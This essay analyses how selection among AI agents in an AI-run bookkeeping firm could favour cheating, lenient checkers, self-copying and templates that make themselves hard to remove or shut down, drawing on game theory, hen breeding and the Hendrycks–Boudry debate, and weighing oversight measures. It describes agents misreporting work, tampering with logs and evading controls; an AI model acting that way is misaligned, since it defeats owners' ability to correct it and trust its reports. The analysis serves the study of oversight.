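Harré uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a firm could punish individual agents. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year in jail, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting saves a player one year whatever the other does, but if both defect, each serves twice as long as if both had cooperated.

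Harré then adds a record of each player's defections. A player with k defections on record serves an extra λk years for a new one, where λ sets the severity. With λ at 0.4, the first defection brings no extra time, the second brings 0.4 years, the third 0.8 and the fourth 1.2. The fourth penalty is longer than the year saved by defecting, so from then on cooperating is better whatever the other player does. An agent that plans ahead might stop sooner to avoid adding to its record. Harré suggests the record could fade with time, so that a few old mistakes don't count against an agent for ever.

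In a firm of AI agents, the penalty's effect depends on whether the record belongs to each instance or to the template. If each instance has its own record and the firm shuts instances down after three jobs, none of them faces the penalty of 1.2 years. A template's record would last longer, but an edited copy under a new name might start with an empty record. The example also assumes that the firm detects every defection. If it detected only one in ten, the extra sentence would have to exceed ten years to deter a player who cared only about the average outcome.

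Monitoring, enforcement and updating the rules all cost money. Harré compares this with tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a player copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat needs no central record, and the players bear its costs themselves, but it works only if they meet again. If a firm pairs three hundred agents at random for each job, an agent has a one in 299 chance of getting the same partner on the next job.

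### Who polices the police

Central punishment can fail if offenders can influence the authority that punishes them. In the model from *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, central punishment stopped sustaining cooperation once some players could bribe the authority. Giving the authority more power to punish made things worse, because it kept ordinary players from punishing free riders themselves. Cooperation recovered when the authority was weak enough for them to do so.

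In *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) write that earlier game theory had shown that cooperation can survive even if punishers are corrupt, meaning that they defect without being punished. Their model shows that small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilise this corruption. That may help explain why many human societies, and some insect ones, combine high cooperation with little corruption.

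Lenient checkers might spread through an AI-run firm even without bribery if the manager gave more instances to the checkers that approve the most returns per hour. Rewarding checkers for every fault they report would favour those that object to sound work.

One remedy would be to plant known faults in a small share of returns and reward checkers for finding them. This resembles the small payments in Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's model. It would, however, favour checkers good at finding the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. The firm could also take checkers out of the competition by fixing their template and their number. The checkers could then no longer evolve towards leniency, but a better checker could not spread until a person or another process installed it.

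### Identical copies

If every tax instance runs from the same template, the manager can copy some more than others without changing the firm, because the covariance in the Price equation is zero when the agents don't differ. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* makes the related point that families always have some potential for conflict unless their members are clones. Instances of one template can be more alike than a body's cells, which diverge through mutation.

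Instances can still diverge through their memories. Suppose the average instance finishes ten returns an hour, with a standard deviation of two, and the manager copies the best tenth, which average about 13.5. If the manager copies only the template, the new instances average ten again. If the manager also copies the best instances' saved notes, and those notes account for a fifth of the variance in scores, the new instances average 10.7. That fifth is heritable variation, and selection can act on it even though every instance has the same model and original prompt.

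Separate roles can have a similar effect. An instance that handles bakeries may finish more returns than an identical one that handles building firms because bakery returns are shorter. If the manager copies the first instance along with its role, the firm gets more bakery specialists whether or not it has more bakeries to serve. So a firm that wants its agents to stay identical for the purposes of selection must either copy them without their notes and roles or give every new instance the same ones.

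Identical agents don't necessarily follow their owner's instructions. In Frank's model, clones (r = 1) don't compete, but they don't police one another either, because policing evolves only when r is below 1 − c. The model contains no owner, and "cooperation" in it means only that members serve the group, so a group of copies might cooperate very well on something the owner had forbidden. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents acted together in July 2026 in ways their developer had not sanctioned. An owner who uses identical copies removes rivalry among the agents but then needs checks from outside the group.

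### Selecting hens by the cage

Team rewards leave differences among agents in place but stop members of a team from gaining at one another's expense. Frank developed the general principle in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (2003), which credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with an early version. For example, when an animal makes eggs or sperm, each chromosome of a pair normally has an equal chance of being passed on, so a gene can do better only if the whole animal has more offspring. In much the same way, if a firm copied every member of a successful team equally, an agent could do better only if its whole team did.

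The best-known experiment of this kind used hens. Hens in a shared cage may injure or kill one another, and a hen that lays well may do so partly by keeping others from food, so a breeder who picks the best layers may be picking the most aggressive birds. Starting in 1982, Muir instead housed each sire family (the daughters of one father) together in a cage and kept or rejected the family as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). He also kept an unselected control line in single-bird cages.

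| Measure for the selected line | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By the sixth generation, the selected hens had about the same death rate in shared cages as control hens housed alone (9.1%). Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Longer survival accounts for most of the extra eggs. If the hens had lived for 348 days but kept their old laying rate, each would have produced about 181 eggs.

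These results show that selecting groups can work very quickly, but they don't measure how much better it works than selecting individuals, because Muir had no line in which he picked the best single hens. He also kept no unselected hens in shared cages, so changes in conditions between generations might explain part of the improvement.

Housing sisters together also helped. If Muir had caged unrelated hens, good and bad birds would have averaged out, and the cages would have differed little. In cages of twelve, the inherited differences between cages are almost twice as large with half-sisters as with unrelated birds. A firm could get a similar benefit by building each team from templates that had already worked together, so that the teams differed more and their results were easier to tell apart.

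### Evolving AI agents in groups

Recent AI systems come close to Muir's design but don't quite match it. The closest is GEA, which Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) describe in *Group-Evolving Agents*. GEA builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive of coding agents. In each round it chooses two parents instead of one, and they share their past code changes, a failed task and the record of how they attempted it. Each parent then uses the shared material to produce one child.

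To choose parents, GEA multiplies each agent's success rate by the square root of its novelty. An agent's novelty is the average distance between the set of tasks it solves and the sets solved by the four agents most similar to it. An agent with a success rate of 45% and a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.135, so it ranks above one with a success rate of 60% and a novelty of 0.04, which scores 0.12.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolved one agent at a time. They gave both systems the same sequence of language models and let each produce the same number of agents. On SWE-bench, they used a subset of tasks that people had checked.

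| Result | GEA | One agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent on SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Fifth-best agent on SWE-bench Verified | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Best agent on Polyglot | 88.3% | 68.3% |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best one (SWE-bench) | 17 | 9 |
| Average rounds needed to repair a planted bug | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The advantage seems to come from sharing. Weng and colleagues identified the nine tool improvements that mattered most on SWE-bench. GEA's best agent combined eight of them. The other system's best agent combined only five, because some of the others had appeared in separate lineages that never exchanged anything. The repair test is less informative, since GEA's faulty agent had a working partner to learn from and the other system's did not.

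GEA selects individual agents rather than teams. It ranks parents one by one, tests each child on its own and adds each working child to the archive separately, so a pair may stay together for only one round. To copy Muir's design, it would have to score pairs on joint work and keep or discard both members together. Its results are therefore evidence that agents improve faster when they share what they learn, but they don't show whether selecting whole teams would make agents cooperate better.

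Sharing also carries a risk that selecting cages does not, because an agent that found a way to cheat a test could pass the method to a partner from a different line of descent. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evolution may conflict with what people intend, and that the resulting code may become hard to understand.

### What each restraint costs

Selecting teams is a less precise way to find good agents than selecting individuals. Suppose ninety agents differ in skill, their skills add up, and the firm assigns them at random to thirty teams of three. The best agent will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the members of the best team will average only about 1.2 above it, because selecting a team includes its weaker members. Individual selection can lose this advantage if the most skilled agents get their results by harming colleagues, as aggressive hens may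 do.

Running one template ends the search among rival templates inside the firm. It is the easiest restraint to operate, but the firm then gets a better template only if someone looks for one elsewhere. Policing keeps rival templates, but it takes up working time and can punish useful departures from the rules. Suppose agents try 100 new shortcuts, of which 90 are harmful and 10 useful. A checker that blocks 95% of the harmful shortcuts and 50% of the useful ones lets through 4.5 harmful and 5 useful shortcuts on average. A stricter checker that blocks 99% of the harmful shortcuts and 80% of the useful ones lets through about 1 harmful and 2 useful shortcuts.

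These losses matter only if competition was finding better agents, and in the bookkeeping firm it was not. At the invented prices used earlier and in the table, an hour's work is worth $400 from templates A and B but only $240 from the faster template C.

| Arrangement | Average value of an hour's work after ten weeks | Can a better template spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Compete on returns per hour | $279 | Only if it is also faster |
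| One template, chosen at random | $347 on average, but either $400 or $240 in any one firm | No |
| Teams of one template each, rewarded for returns per hour | $279 | Only if it is also faster |
| Policing that takes a tenth of all working time and corrects every score | About $360 | Yes, unless checkers mistake it for a shortcut |

Team rewards don't help here because template C harms clients and the firm rather than its teammates. Muir counted survival and eggs, which are what an egg producer needs, but the bookkeeping manager would still be counting returns. Policing does best in this example only because the checkers find every fault. If they found none, the firm would lose a tenth of its working time to checking, template C would spread as before, and an hour's work would be worth about $251.

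The ranking could easily reverse with a better score. Intel's rule for allocating factory space worked by comparing several products, and a firm committed to a single product would have depended on its leaders to notice that the market had changed.

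## Whether managed selection is Darwinian, and what follows for human direction

When the bookkeeping firm's manager starts more instances of its highest-scoring templates, it acts much like a farmer choosing which sheep to breed. Farmers have mostly got the animals they wanted. Natural selection, which no one directs, has produced, among other things, parasites and lions that kill other lions' cubs. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether AI development is more like breeding or natural selection. Their dispute concerns AI systems in general, so applying it to AI-run firms requires inference.

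### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety started the current debate with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. This doesn't require the systems to reproduce, since developers can imitate or redesign a successful one. He also argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Template C, which skipped checking receipts and took over most of the firm's tax work, would count as selfish.

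Competition between companies drives the process. In an illustrative story by Hendrycks, companies give agents open-ended tasks and some limits. Most tell their agents not to break the law, but a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. That agent usually behaves like the others but has more options. Companies that hold back lose to those that don't. When an agent has gone months without needing correction, its company stops checking its work to save money. Eventually AI systems develop the next AI systems, and people lose their influence over what those will be like.

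Rule-breaking agents can spread through a firm even if breaking rules earns them only slightly more. Suppose one job in fifty offers a chance to break a rule profitably, and taking it earns as much as five ordinary jobs. An agent that takes these chances earns 8% more than one that doesn't. If a manager copied agents every week in proportion to their earnings, the rule-breakers would go from 1% of the agents to half in about 60 weeks. A test of twenty jobs would include no such chance two times out of three, so the manager usually couldn't use it to tell the two kinds apart.

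Hendrycks's argument is weakest in the step from AI systems spreading to AI systems harming people. He lists real usefulness among the traits that help a system spread, along with merely seeming useful and being hard to switch off. Which of these traits becomes most common depends on what the people or programs doing the selecting reward, and his critics focus on this point.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through, starting with a definition of natural selection that covers breeding but reaching a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which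 nobody does the choosing.

Boudry and Friederich build on Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian, and treat foresight as the most important difference between AI development and evolution in the wild. Designers can use foresight to decide which changes to try and which to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think foresight about which to keep matters more. AI companies also borrow from one another and sometimes redesign a product from scratch, so lines of descent are tangled and evolution takes large jumps.

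Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, they would have gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree that the result could be as grave as Hendrycks fears.

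They don't think market competition amounts to going feral. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and accidents are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

This comparison works best where customers soon learn of the harm and know whom to blame. A plane crash makes the news within hours, but a bakery can't tell whether an agent matched its receipts to its accounts until the fine arrives, and meanwhile firms compete on price and speed. Boudry and Friederich concede that regulators may find AI harder than aircraft because it has so many uses and engineers poorly understand how it works, but they see no reason for either difficulty to favour selfish systems.

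Darwin described a middle case, "unconscious selection", which they mention but don't apply to AI. People change a breed without meaning to, by keeping the animals they like best. The rise of template C is closer to this than to deliberate breeding. The manager deliberately chose fast agents, but nobody wanted agents that ignore receipts. Knowing the manager's aim lets us predict that the agents will be fast, but it helps little in predicting how they achieve that speed.

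### Why breeding can go wrong

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS about AI that can evolve. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. One of the paper's examples of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, worlds like this have produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

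The two scenarios are close to what Boudry and Friederich call domesticated and feral. The disagreement is about how much safety breeding provides. Farmers have selected animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, such as the taste of their milk. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people have more of it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says selection for intelligence will therefore make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

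Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any person and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program only chooses chess moves. An agent that manages other agents needs to be good at writing instructions, handling permissions and persuading people to approve things, and it would need the same abilities to get around its owner. Boudry's main point is that ability doesn't by itself bring a wish to escape, and chess shows this. It is much weaker evidence about how hard control would be if selection favoured escape for some other reason.

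Another objection is that nobody is in overall charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify openly available models and agent templates, so many users and companies do the selecting. Müller and colleagues think this is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of unconnected breeders also produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, and that breeders with different tastes should push AI systems in different directions. The second point holds if their tastes differ, but bookkeeping clients nearly all want cheap, quick returns, so firms that serve them may select for much the same traits without coordinating.

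In July 2026, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument alongside *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that even breeding under human control can go wrong because testing complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic". The tester sees what the system does but not why, so rare but catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. For instance, if a template makes a disastrous mistake in one return in 10,000, a test of 1,000 returns will miss it nine times out of ten. If the bookkeeping firm then runs ninety instances of that template, each finishing ten returns an hour, it will make the mistake about once every eleven working hours.

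Boudry also responds, in *What Does AI Want?*, that nearly all breeding has been phenotypic, since breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This is true, but breeders also made mistakes. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A farmer could discard one bad crop, but a bad template runs in every instance at once. An AI-run firm does have an advantage over dog breeders, because people can read its prompts. Anyone comparing the three tax templates could see that one doesn't mention receipts. The objection is stronger for the underlying model, and for a repository of thousands of agent-written skills that nobody has time to read.

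The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry says that in biology, successful deception leaves more copies of the deceiver's genes. He argues that a language model's false statements only look like deception, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives the user in front of it. For the deception to be Darwinian, he adds, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on.

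A firm that copies agents by score can supply that missing stake. If an instance reports unchecked returns as checked and the manager believes it, its template gets more instances, so differential copying rewards the deception, as in Boudry's account of biology. The deception could be heritable if it came from the template or from saved notes. But nobody has observed it building up over many generations. The agent that tampered with its log in the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared after only two modifications.

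### Where foresight ends in a firm

The bookkeeping firm's manager uses a criterion to choose which agents get copied, as a breeder does. Boudry and Friederich think that even an AI free of human control might direct its own evolution by explicit criteria, and that such selection wouldn't be blind either. In a firm, however, the manager is itself an agent with a template, and some process also determines which managers remain in use.

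The owner might read how three manager templates choose among agents, compare the results and keep the one whose methods seem sound. In that case a person is deliberately selecting the managers' criteria. But suppose an investor owns 500 such firms, never looks at how their managers work, and each year copies the 50 most profitable firms and closes the 50 least profitable. The managers' criteria then spread or disappear according to profit alone. Each manager may plan very intelligently, but nobody has chosen the goals it plans for.

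Boudry would probably object that the wish for profit is a human purpose, as he says of tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. He would be right about responsibility, since the investor is to blame for not looking. But knowing that the investor wants profit doesn't help much in predicting what the firms will be like, because firms can make a profit in many ways. The investor completely controls the firms' reproduction, so they are domesticated by the usual definition, but the investor has used that control to select for only one trait, profitability.

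A better way to locate the boundary is to find the highest level at which a person would change the selection criterion if they disliked the results. An owner who would close a profitable firm because its clients keep getting fined is still directing selection among firms. If no one would do this, only the market can correct a manager that uses a bad score.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, built a model that shows how slow such a correction can be. Each member of a lineage takes action a with probability f and otherwise takes action b. In each generation, the environment rewards a with probability p and b the rest of the time, and members that took the wrong action leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest when f equals p, because some of its members then succeed in either case, in the best proportion. With any other f, the growth it loses per generation, measured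 in logarithms, is

R(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In their example, p has just changed from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 has f = 0.6, and the rest have f = 0.4. With natural selection alone, the population needs about 145 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth. It needs only about 6 when the rest can also learn, try one variant of themselves per generation and pass on their gains.

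Lo and Zhao then give the search a faulty evaluator, which aims at the wrong value of f. The search is just as fast, but it converges on the wrong value, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Natural selection still acts on real results, so the rare lineage with the right value eventually wins. If the evaluator aims at 0.5, that lineage gains about 2% per generation, so by the formula above it would take about 460 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. A smaller error does less harm in each generation but lasts much longer. If the evaluator aims at 0.55, the same growth would take about 1,800 generations.

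The manager's search for better templates corresponds to the fast process, and the firm's success in the market corresponds to the slow one. A generation of firms may last months or years, so waiting 460 generations is not a realistic remedy. But the model assumes that nobody repairs the evaluator, and an attentive owner could change the score in an afternoon. The model also defines the right behaviour as whatever multiplies fastest. In a market, that means whatever keeps firms solvent and growing, which is all that Gwern's outer process tests. This behaviour may differ from what the owner or the public wants.

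### If the firm suppresses selection among its agents

If a firm locks its repository, fixes the number of instances of each template and starts every offshoot with one template per job, its agents have almost no way to spread at its expense, and its offshoots closely resemble it. Selection between firms can then build on the differences between them. The firm will probably also work better from day to day, but it won't necessarily do what its owner wants. Similarly, a sheep's cells work for the sheep's benefit, but sheep suit farmers only because farmers have decided for thousands of years which ones may breed.

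Selection between firms would favour anything that helps a firm survive and found other firms, including traits that work against its owner. Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so involved in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance, and expects the second to last longer. A bookkeeping firm might keep its clients' records in a form that only its own agents can use, or sign long contracts that make closing expensive. An agent may have proposed either for sound commercial reasons, but the firms that happened to do more of this would outlast the others.

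This would usually happen slowly. Suppose that in each round of founding and closing, owners try to close one firm in ten for reasons unrelated to profit, and that half of these attempts fail when the firm is hard to close. A hard-to-close firm then has a 95% chance of surviving each round, compared with 90% for other firms. If both types founded new firms equally often, hard-to-close firms would need about 85 rounds to grow from 1% of firms to half. At one round a year, that is longer than a human lifetime. In a firm that copies agents weekly, a template with the same relative advantage would grow from 1% to half of the agents in under two years.

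It also requires firms to be copied with some variation. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) experimented with language models that reproduce in an environment that runs and trains them. It found that selection made them better at replicating, but that a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving. Locked firms would therefore need people, or whatever process edits their repositories between generations, to produce new variants.

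The traits that accumulate need not be bad for anyone else. If clients can easily compare firms and prefer those that let them take their records elsewhere, being hard to leave becomes a disadvantage for a firm. The aviation example shows a market selecting firms for something the public wanted. But owners would have less warning if selection favored harmful traits. Hendrycks expects companies to drop oversight of agents that have gone a long time without needing correction, and a firm without internal conflict would reach that point soonest.

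### If agents go on competing

Now suppose that the firm copies agents by score and lets them edit the skills they share. Its offshoots inherit whatever has spread most recently, so they resemble their parent less, and the effects of selection between firms accumulate less. Such firms are unlikely to become good at outlasting their owners. But the agents inside them evolve over weeks, which limits any reassurance an owner might take from this.

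Template C spread by leaving out work, but another template could spread by making itself hard to remove. It might write skills that only its own instances can maintain, until forty of the firm's procedures depend on them. If a manager tried to delete the template, the firm's output would fall and the manager would restore it. Hendrycks describes an AI that nobody can conveniently switch off, and here the firm's own manager faces that problem. The template wouldn't need great intelligence to do this; Szathmáry's institute gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without being able to think.

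If templates can't leave the firm, the damage they do is limited, because a firm overrun by them eventually fails and they disappear with it, though its clients may suffer first. If owners exchange agents and skills freely, that limit is gone, and the market for templates starts to look like an ecosystem, even though people may decide on each import.

Boudry thinks that even feral AI would probably not be catastrophic. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and writers of computer viruses have fought the makers of antivirus software for decades without either side winning permanently. He expects that well-behaved AI systems would hunt down the others. His argument is about survival, but humans could lose direction of AI long before survival was in question. A firm could carry a stable population of self-serving templates for years and remain profitable while doing much of its work in ways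 its owner never approved. The agents that hunt for these templates would also have to keep their own standards, and they may not if the manager copies checkers according to how many returns they approve.

Firms can move from one situation to the other. Those that restrain harmful competition among their agents should last longer, so selection between firms could spread the restraint, much as it may have done in animal evolution. Write-back works against this by making learning easy. If an owner solves the problem of self-serving agents by locking the repository, the firm also becomes a better unit of selection, which makes it more important that someone decides which firms get copied and why.

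### Central control and lineage records

Szathmáry's institute reports that the three researchers want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. They want complete control because partial control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For example, if a control stops 99% of ordinary agents' attempts to copy themselves but only 90% of a rare variant's, and the copies go on to copy themselves, the ratio of variant to ordinary copies rises tenfold each round. A variant that starts as one in a thousand would make up about half of all copies after three rounds.

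The argument applies to agents that can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite reports that current systems have done this, including by breaking into other computers. Boudry doubts that this means dangerous evolution is near. He also rejects their appeal to the precautionary principle, which he thinks counts the risks of a technology but ignores what is lost by doing without it. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

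Selection may continue in an AI-run firm even if a person approves every copy, so it is important to specify which kind of reproduction people control. No one could approve each instance when a manager starts hundreds a week. People could approve each new firm, and refuse to copy firms that are hard to close or keep getting their clients fined. But this would achieve little if the approver looked only at profit, like the investor with 500 firms, and it wouldn't affect competition among agents inside existing firms. To direct that competition, people would have to control changes to templates, skills and instance counts, and there are probably too many of these for them to review.

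Centralisation also makes mistakes in the selection criteria harder to detect. If one body approved every firm, its criteria would shape all of them, and there would be no firms selected under different criteria for comparison. Müller and colleagues accept limits on competition for the sake of safety. Those limits may be worthwhile for agents that can spread across the internet unaided, but they are harder to justify for a bookkeeping firm similar to hundreds of others.

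The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose are less ambitious and easier to fit to a firm. The records would cover prompts, memories, reward models and tool libraries, and Rana and Singh would tie them to conditions for release. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, an independent system would log risky actions, and developers would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance.

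Revocable signatures would help most against agents that spread inside firms. Once someone had traced the fines to template C, its developer could disable it in the original firm and all 32 copies at once. The records would show where it had gone, including into firms that had only imported it, but somebody would still have to investigate to find out that it had succeeded by skipping receipts. Complete records would also include the manager's scores and the instance counts, because template C took over without any edits to prompts. The records also have to be kept out of the agents' reach.

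Rana and Singh wrote their conditions for agent systems, but an owner could extend the shutdown tests to whole firms. Before copying a firm, the owner could measure how long it would take to close it and move its clients elsewhere. If that time kept rising across generations, it would be early evidence that selection was favouring firms that are hard to close. Firms might evolve to pass the test without becoming easier to close, so the owner would occasionally have to shut one down for real.

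All these measures cost money, and a firm that skips them can charge less. Lo and Zhao recommend independent evaluation and, where assessment can't keep up, limits on how much an AI system searches for improvements. A firm that did this alone would probably lose clients to faster rivals. Rules that bind every firm would remove that disadvantage. Earlier and larger penalties would too, and they change what the market selects without anyone controlling which firms get copied. If the tax office audited a random sample of returns within a month, template C would begin to cost its firm money after four rounds of copying instead of fifty. Even then, the manager would keep spreading it until someone included the fines in its score.
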